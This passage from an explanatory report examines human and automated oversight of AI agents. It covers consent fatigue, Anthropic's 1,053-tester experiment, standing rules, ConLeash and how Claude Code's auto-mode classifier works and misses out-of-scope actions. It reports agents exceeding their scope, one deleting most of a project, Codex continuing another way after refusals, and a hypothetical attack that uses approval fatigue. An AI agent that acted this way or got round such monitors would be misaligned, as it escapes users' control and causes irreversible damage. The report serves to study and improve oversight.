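Only the first stage uses confirmation. In the other two, a physician can contact a patient or correct the system, but can't stop a bad prescription before it goes out.

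Accounts of the later stages differ. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), physicians review cases daily in the second stage and check a sample each week in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which draws on the company's own post, reports that physicians review cases at least weekly in the second stage and check a 10% sample each month in the third. In that version, they also continue to review every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a human.

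Besides reaching the required number of patients, the company must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state before moving on, ABC News reports. Such transitions can take a while, judging by an earlier Utah pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. Its plan called for physicians to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The pilot was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covered the results of the first five months.

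The safety targets are useful but can't show that serious harm is very rare. If 3% of patients had a serious adverse event, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100. Similarly, if a fault led to ten bad prescriptions, a random 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time, although some of those patients might report side effects.

Starting with acne limits the harm these gaps can do. The system prescribes only topical treatments, chooses from pathways that people have approved in advance, and doesn't handle severe cases. The company also remains responsible when physicians stop approving each prescription. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's outputs cause, a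 protection that few users of shopping agents have.

Ana could loosen her own confirmations gradually, but she would have much less evidence. An agent that got 45% of its bookings wrong would still have about a 5% chance of getting five in a row right. Its provider could learn more from thousands of customers' bookings, though an average wouldn't tell Ana how well the agent handles her unusual requests. She could reasonably start by dropping confirmation for fares she can cancel cheaply and keeping it for non-refundable ones. If the provider replaces the model, the agent's record becomes weaker evidence, and she should go back to confirming more of its actions.

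## Consent fatigue: what people do with repeated prompts

A confirmation protects Ana only if she notices when something is wrong with the request. As requests multiply, she reviews them less carefully and is less likely to notice. This is called consent fatigue, though people who work on coding agents, which write and run software, usually call it approval fatigue.

Ana could approve a bad request on the fortieth prompt of the day for several reasons, which need different remedies:

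| Cause | What happens | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | After many harmless requests, Ana presses "Allow" automatically | Fewer prompts, breaks, and test requests that show when her attention has dropped |
| An uninformative prompt | Ana reads the request but can't tell what the action will do | Showing the consequence instead of a technical command |
| A judgement that checking isn't worth it | Ana could work out what the action does, but expects this to cost more time than it saves | Quicker checks, reversible actions, or no prompt at all |

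One click can have more than one cause. Uninformative prompts probably also speed up habituation, since Ana gains nothing by reading them.

### Prompts before AI agents

Consent fatigue was a problem with browsers and phones long before it was one with agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that Android users gave permission requests limited attention and often didn't understand them, and that people became less attentive to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

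Google responded by making some prompts in Chrome easier to ignore. Websites often ask to send notifications, and Google tested a less intrusive version of that request on 40 million users. *Don't Interrupt Me*, by Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, reports that the rate at which people denied requests fell by 22.5% on desktop computers and 30% on Android, while the rate at which they granted them fell by only 3.7% and 5%. People therefore made fewer needless decisions and mostly still found the prompts they wanted. Chrome later added a model that quiets the prompt when it predicts that a user is very unlikely to agree. In a survey of about 13,100 users, 84% rated the quieting as at least moderately helpful.

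A visitor can ignore a website's request for access and carry on reading. But if a user ignores an agent's request, the work stops, which gives the user a reason to press "Allow" just to get it moving. Cookie banners are more like agents' prompts than website access requests are, because many of them cover the page until the visitor answers.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence about agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published when the company changed how its coding agent handles permissions. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether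 the tester approved it, and approving it did not run anything dangerous.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers:

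| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, so these commands were also harder than average for people. Software developer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

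Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat.

The fall looks like habituation, but the researchers did not assign session length at random, and people who approve quickly may get through more prompts. Suppose 80% of testers are careful and catch 20% of dangerous commands, while the other 20% are hasty and catch 5%. If only the hasty ones ever reach 50 prompts, the catch rates are:

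- Early: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%
- After 50 prompts: 5%

These match the experiment even though nobody's attention has changed. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the data can't be used to compare the same person's performance early and late. A better test would give everyone a long session and plant the command at a random point.

The low detection rate at the start of a session is more striking than the later decline. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue that built up during the session can't explain most of the misses. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work, and others may not have recognised the danger.

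Others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers might therefore have refused more often on their own projects. But knowing someone was evaluating them may also have made them more careful than usual.

People do much better when spotting danger is their only task. In an online game about approving agents' commands, players caught about two-thirds of threats across 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. That is nearly five times the testers' rate. The comparison is rough because the players and commands differed, but it suggests that many people who can recognise a dangerous command don't look for one while trying to finish other work.

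The reported results also omit how often testers refused harmless commands, which matters because a tester who refused every command would have scored 100% without getting any work done. Anthropic was also testing its own product in support of a decision to make it the default. Still, the gap of 75 percentage points is large enough for the main finding to hold even if the measurements were off by a lot. The experiment is good evidence that routine prompts stop few dangerous commands in similar settings, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to a developer working on a live customer database.

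### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Neither figure is strong evidence of consent fatigue by itself, because nearly all the requests are probably safe.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful user refuses all 10, along with 290 harmless requests she doesn't want. A careless user refuses 300 requests at random, which include an average of 0.3 dangerous requests. Both users approve 97% of requests, so to tell them apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous, as the researchers did in the experiment.

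The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that people will push back on some questions. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and gives them something to disagree with. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design, so the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't measure a difference in how carefully people review.

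Users' settings show that some people remove the prompts altogether. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run nearly anything. Separately, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

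Some automatic approval may be a considered choice. The Decoder reports Anthropic figures showing that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That makes sense for edits they can undo, but they may not be quick enough to stop a deletion or a payment.

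### When more questions protect less

For the non-refundable 600-euro fare in the earlier example, the expected loss without a question was 6 euros, and a question cost Ana 0.50 euros' worth of attention. How much the question saves depends on her chance of noticing a problem:

| Chance that Ana notices | Value of asking (euros) | Worth 0.50 euros? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 | Yes |
| 17% | 1.02 | Yes |
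| 13.6% | 0.82 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.30 | No |

The prompt is no longer worth showing when Ana's chance of noticing falls below about 8.3%. The three lower rates come from the coding experiment, and she would probably do better with a clear question about a flight.

A reflexive click takes a second, so it may cost her far less than 0.50 euros. If it cost 0.05 euros, the prompt would still be worth showing if she caught only 5% of mistakes. But 5.70 of the 6 euros of expected loss would remain, so a designer shouldn't count on the prompt as a safeguard.

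Needless questions can cancel most of the benefit of an important one. Suppose Ana catches half of all mistakes when the agent asks only about the fare, and that this saves her 3 euros on average. Then suppose the agent also asks about 50 calendar entries, each with a 1% chance of a 5-euro mistake, and her catch rate drops to 5%. The fare prompt now saves her 0.30 euros on average and the calendar prompts together save about 0.13, for a total of about 0.43 euros.

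*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a model in which each question tires the reviewer. In the model, more oversight makes the system less safe beyond a certain number of questions.

An attacker could exploit consent fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. A malicious web page might get a user's agent to ask dozens of harmless questions before the one that sends the user's money away. The system could defend against this by pausing the agent when it asks unusually often, instead of passing on every question.

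### How reviewers change over months

People may also become less careful over months of working with agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 2025 data from GitHub, a site where developers share code. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews asking for changes halved. Between the first and last tenths, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

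The rise in approval may have been partly a sensible response to better code, since the agents received updates during the period. Better code doesn't seem to explain all of it, because approval rose with a reviewer's own experience but hardly at all with the calendar date, and the pull requests didn't get smaller. The reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about everything either, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

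Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers who find fewer faults will write fewer comments even if they read just as carefully. Without an independent measure of code quality, the data can't distinguish habituation from justified trust.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests putting known errors into an agent's output to check whether the user catches them. An employer would need to plant quite a few before drawing conclusions about one person, because someone who normally catches half of all errors has a one in eight chance of missing three in a row. The tests also add to the user's workload.

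### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people are describing their own habits.

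The interviews contain examples of different causes of consent fatigue. One practitioner stopped caring after the agent kept asking for similar permissions, which sounds like habituation. Another thought constant prompts defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Reminding this person to pay attention would not address the objection.

Many practitioners save their attention for requests that look risky. About 77% check more carefully when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, but it fails when a dangerous request looks routine.

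People have less reason to read an agent's next request if refusing earlier ones seems to have little effect. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that users may repeatedly approve requests because they are tired or facing a deadline, so a system that learns from past decisions could turn those approvals into lasting permissions if it treats them as preferences.

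People who are careful elsewhere are not necessarily careful with prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about the code their agents write and the actions their agents ask to take. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did so, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

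Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who let agents do more may come across more problems, so the gap doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless. But it suggests that another warning would achieve little.

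Developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving more without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. This makes it less likely that the testers in Anthropic's experiment would have been much more careful if the stakes had been real. But both surveys relied on volunteers and self-reports, so their percentages are only a rough guide to developers in general.

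### When the prompt hides the consequence

Even a rested, attentive person can't judge an action from a prompt that doesn't explain it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give them enough information. Some involved both.

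In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex displayed a chain of shell commands for approval, including error handling and a search, and offered not to ask again about the editing command. The one-word change itself would have been much easier to check. Short commands can be just as opaque. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

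The same command can also be safe for one person and dangerous for another. scalex.dev gives the example of an agent that requests access to .zshrc, a file of command-line settings. Many developers keep passwords for online services in it, so letting the agent read it would disclose them. The risk is much lower for someone who keeps those passwords elsewhere. If the prompt shows only the file name, the user has to remember whether the file contains passwords.

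Mistakes like these can be permanent. Among the reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack where the outcome was known, 40% involved damage that the user couldn't fully reverse. These figures don't show how often agents cause harm, because people rarely publish a report when nothing went wrong. A single report can also involve other factors besides user review. The model contributed to the problem in 168 of the 290 reports, and failures in the software around it contributed in 218, so better consent prompts would solve only part of the problem.

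*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval screens that show the consequence of the pending action and restate what the user wanted. In the earlier example of a hidden instruction in an email, Ana's agent would ask to send a message, which sounds harmless. A better prompt would warn her that the message contains a password-reset link and is going to a stranger.

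Another remedy is to let the agent make changes provisionally and show the user the result. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. YoloFS still has to ask before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a disclosure. Ana could review a trip this way only if the hotel or airline offered something similar, such as a provisional booking.

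### Checking without finding the mistake

People can also put effort into a check and still miss the mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks they could run. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

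Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, so asking people whether they are sure would be a poor safeguard.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required check, for example by running the code again or asking the agent to check its own work. But only 35 cases produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in five of those the participant misread the evidence.

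In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges left out refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the defect. A participant could have found it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero. Similarly, Ana could confirm the price and the passenger's name on her booking and feel that she had checked it. To discover that it is for the wrong week, she would have to compare the date with the conference programme.

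After seeing how their first three solutions performed, participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They did extra checks about as often as before, but chose better where to do them. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a visible mistake may sharpen attention only briefly.

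Catch rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate depends on which defects the researchers chose. It also doesn't measure fatigue, since many of the failures came from people not knowing what to check. A designer can help with that by showing the date on the booking next to the date of the conference.

### When skipping the check makes sense

Some people skip checks because they have judged, even if only roughly, that checking isn't worth the effort. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, regular AI users said they checked less when a task mattered little, when they were short of time, or when the AI had already done well.

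Approving a prompt without reading it can be the right choice. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 would cost Ana 1,000 euros if she approved it, and reading each one carefully would give her a 50% chance of spotting the bad one. Reading a prompt is then worth 0.05 euros to her on average. If it takes 20 seconds and she values her time at 30 euros an hour, reading costs her about 0.17 euros, so she would be better off not doing it.

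Her employer might disagree. If the same mistake would also cost the company 20,000 euros, careful reading is worth another euro per prompt to the company, but Ana still has to make the effort. Telling her to be more careful doesn't change this. The company could pay for the time by setting aside part of her day for reviews, or reduce the possible loss by keeping backups. It could also take the decision away from her when a loss that large is possible.

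People can also turn off prompts for one task and leave them off after it ends. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Turning it off may have been reasonable for the clean-up, but the protection should have come back on afterwards.

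### What the click still proves

Of the functions that Fuller gave to formalities, consent fatigue weakens the evidentiary one least. The record of the sixtieth click is as precise as that of the first, but by then the user has largely stopped pausing to think. Someone investigating a loss may see the record and wrongly assume that the user did pause.

The experiment is a reason to be careful about blaming the person who clicked. About 86% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so if Ana does the same, that is little evidence that she is more careless than other people. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving the final approval to a user isn't enough to establish meaningful responsibility. Ana may still be legally bound by what the agent did, but whoever designed the prompts decided how many she would see and what information they would contain, and by Ellison's standard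 the design is at fault.

This doesn't excuse every click. To judge a click fairly, an investigator would need to know what the screen showed, how long Ana had it open and how many prompts came before it. Such records may be hard to find, since only 20% of the developers that Wu and colleagues surveyed said they log or audit their agents' actions. If the log showed that Ana approved a 1,400-euro payment after a clear question, her only one that day, it would be reasonable to hold her responsible. If she pressed "Allow" within a second on the sixtieth unreadable command, most of the blame should go to the company that designed the prompts.

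## Standing rules and automated review in place of prompts

If people stop reading prompts, one remedy is to show them fewer. A system can apply a rule that Ana wrote in advance, reuse an approval she has already given, predict what she would decide, or have a separate model review the action. All of these save her time, but they should also stop the actions she would refuse if she were paying attention.

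### Yan's experiment with standing rules

With a standing rule, Ana decides in advance how the agent should treat a class of actions. She might allow it to read her calendar, require it to ask before sending mail, and forbid it to delete anything.

Yan tested such rules in August 2026 on 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel, during which it attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Each participant used one of three designs:

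- Per-action approval: participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Automated review: a model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- Standing rules: participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

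| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

In Yan's adjusted estimates, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the difference from per-action approval was still statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The time saved was small enough that it could be due to chance.

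Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", which left each decision to the participant, 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The group faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 fell under "ask" rules, and participants approved 133 of those. Participants had therefore personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

Selection partly explains why these participants approved so much more at the prompt than the others did. Anyone who chose "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, so the more permissive people were left to answer them. But selection can't explain the whole gap, because overreaching actions ran in 60% of cases under standing rules, even with blocked actions included in the total, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk,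 though the study didn't test this. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a design protects them.

Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more only for the standing-rules group because it was smaller. Among the 94 participants from the random stage, standing rules did even worse, blocking 25 points less than per-action approval and 19 points less than automated review. So the later recruits don't explain the result, although only 16 people in the random stage used standing rules.

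"Ask" was often a sensible choice because the categories were broad. A rule against spending money would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. Still, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, though they couldn't have known that when they set the rule. Some also changed their minds. Participants approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions they were prompted about after answering "never" to that kind of action before the task.

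Narrower rules might settle more cases without a prompt. Ana could let the agent message the conference organisers but require it to ask before messaging anyone else. Yan suggests that the system propose rules like this after repeated approvals and let the user confirm them. The system must also recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by their names and descriptions, but in a simulation, "never" rules that relied on it failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.

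### Reusing an approval within set bounds

The "Always allow" button on many prompts also creates a standing rule, but people often press it in a hurry. If Ana presses it when the agent asks to search her conference folder, she may let the same tool search every folder on her computer. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 of 16 participants used "Always allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

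Their system, ConLeash, reuses an approval only for actions inside the boundary that the user approved. It describes each action by four features: where the information comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does, such as reading or deleting. If φ is the new action and φ′ is an approved boundary, the action can go ahead without a prompt when

φ ⊑ φ′

where ⊑ means "no broader than" and must hold for all four features. Suppose Ana has approved reading the files in her conference folder:

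| Next action | What is broader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read another file in the folder | Nothing | Goes ahead |
| Search her whole home folder | The source | ConLeash asks |
| Delete a file in the folder | The effect | ConLeash asks |

When ConLeash prompts Ana for approval, it offers boundaries of different sizes, such as one file or a whole folder. She can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, and no later approval overrides them. The system tracks sensitive data from step to step, so the agent can't get around a ban on emailing her tax files by compressing one first. A language model translates each action into the four features, and ordinary software compares them with the approved boundaries. The comparison is reliable, but a wrong translation can still wrongly let an action through or cause a needless prompt.

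The 16 participants tried both ConLeash and ordinary permission buttons. They gave a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. Fifteen of them preferred ConLeash. Existing boundaries covered 41.9% of the agent's calls, so those calls needed no prompt. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions participants wrote, but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

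This was a small study, and a lasting approval helps only if its boundary is sensible. ConLeash also depends on the user's answer whenever an action crosses a boundary, which is where Yan's "ask" rules did badly. Its prompts should at least be rarer, and Ana will know from each one that the agent is trying something new.

### Predicting what a person would decide

A system could also learn from Ana's past answers and stop asking. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked each of 205 people whether an assistant could share particular data in 20 scenarios. Participants could say yes or no, and could make the answer permanent or ask to be consulted next time. The researchers then had a language model predict each person's other answers from their earlier ones, some personal details and the choices of people with similar preferences.

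It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. A system that acted only on those confident predictions would still have to ask Ana about the other three quarters.

The 85.1% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers trained and tested the model only on permanent answers, leaving out cases where people wanted to decide again. About 69% of the remaining answers allowed sharing, so a system that always allowed it would have been right that often. The model was right only 66.9% of the time without a person's past answers. With them, it still granted 15.2% of the requests that the person had refused. That error rate may be tolerable for Ana's music preferences, but not for her passport.

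Even a perfect prediction of a user's answers would reproduce the user's mistakes. Participants often shared data that the task didn't need, and they agreed to share it about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary. Answers from months of real prompts could contain far more approvals that people gave without reading, because the participants faced only 20 permission questions and had just answered questions about privacy, which tends to make people more cautious.

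In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, reviewers approved 31% of agents' changes and 38% of human-written ones in January 2025. By June, the approval rate for agents' changes was about 10 percentage points higher than for human-written ones. A system trained on the June reviews would be more lenient than one trained on January's, whether the shift came from justified trust or from habit. A cautious designer could ignore approvals that took under a second, give refusals more weight, and show Ana any new permission before the system uses it.

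### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Automated review doesn't need to know Ana's habits. A separate model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, judges each action against her request and a set of safety rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode handles an action in this order:

1. The user's own rules apply. They can allow an action, block it or force a prompt. Auto mode sets aside rules so broad that they would allow almost any command.
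2. Actions that only read data, and edits to files in the project folder, mostly go ahead without review.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. If nobody is there to answer, the action doesn't run.

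The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to talk it into a bad decision. Claude Code's own requests to the classifier also leave out the results of the agent's tools, which might contain hostile text. As a result, the classifier may not be able to tell whether "job 123" belongs to the user or to a colleague.

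The review has two stages. A quick check either allows or blocks an action, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the model reasons through the case before making the final decision. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

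In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" has asked the agent to tidy a proposed code change, but hasn't mentioned overwriting the project's shared history. Under the current rules, an approval in conversation must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier treats it as a prohibition, but a standing written rule is safer because the prohibition can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation.

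### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March and announced its general release on 10 July. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on individual and small-team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also start using it by default on those plans. By November, new versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan when people used it interactively in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Exceptions included users who had chosen another mode and organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law.

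Some enthusiastic users of auto mode still don't rely on it for certain work. For *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three customers. Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding, but personally checks code reviews before they go to other teams. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health configured it not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, a business software company, checks every action by hand when the agent can change live systems.

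### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's main evidence from real use comes from May and June 2026. The company examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, such as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

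These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. As an invented example, suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, of which 60 involve serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 60:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with serious harm | 60 | 60 |
| All flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Serious harm among flagged sessions | 6% | 2.4% |

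Auto mode looks more than twice as safe in this comparison only because the safety systems flagged more of its harmless sessions. The real bias could also run the other way. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so its users may also have differed from other users in skill or in the work they gave the agent. The comparison fits Anthropic's view that auto mode is safer than typical manual approval, but it is much weaker evidence than the company's experiment with 1,053 testers.

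### Independent tests

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 software operations tasks in which the goal is clear but the permitted targets or the risks are not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets. Part of the reason was that 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were file edits that never reached the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the tasks were so different.

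In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to investigate why reviewers fail. The reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. They blocked authorised actions at about the same rate as unauthorised ones, so there was no good evidence that they could tell the two apart.

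In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention that limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

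| Reviewer | Bad actions approved, original request | Bad actions approved, limits stated | Good actions blocked, original request | Good actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits helped much more consistently than using a stronger model. It also changed what the agents tried to do, and in 384 new runs with the limits stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. This result is probably close to the best case, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key, and real users will forget some of their own limits.

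Some errors remained even when the reviewer had the information it needed. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. In explaining its decisions, it usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. This is the same mistake as buying Ana's 905-euro fare because it is refundable. The decisions also varied from run to run. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 bad actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

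A reviewer can also block an action without judging it. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on identical operations with and without valid permission. Many blocks happened because the review had failed, for example by producing output in an unusable format. A second reviewer removed some errors but also rejected valid permissions. A high block rate may therefore reflect failed reviews rather than caution.

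Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 actions that crossed a boundary the user had approved. Auto mode let 285 of them through, while ConLeash caught 278. The comparison favours ConLeash because it uses ConLeash's definition of a boundary, and the researchers acknowledge that auto mode looks for inherently risky actions instead. Still, many users would want a reviewer to catch what happened in one session, where an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary local file operation.

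### Why per-action approval did well in one study and badly in another

Yan's participants refused 60% of overreach when they approved every action, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Several differences probably contributed.

Yan's participants answered 18 prompts, far fewer than some of the testers, but the testers did badly even early in their sessions. The content of the prompts probably matters more than the number. People can understand "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" without technical knowledge, but even a programmer can miss what a shell command does.

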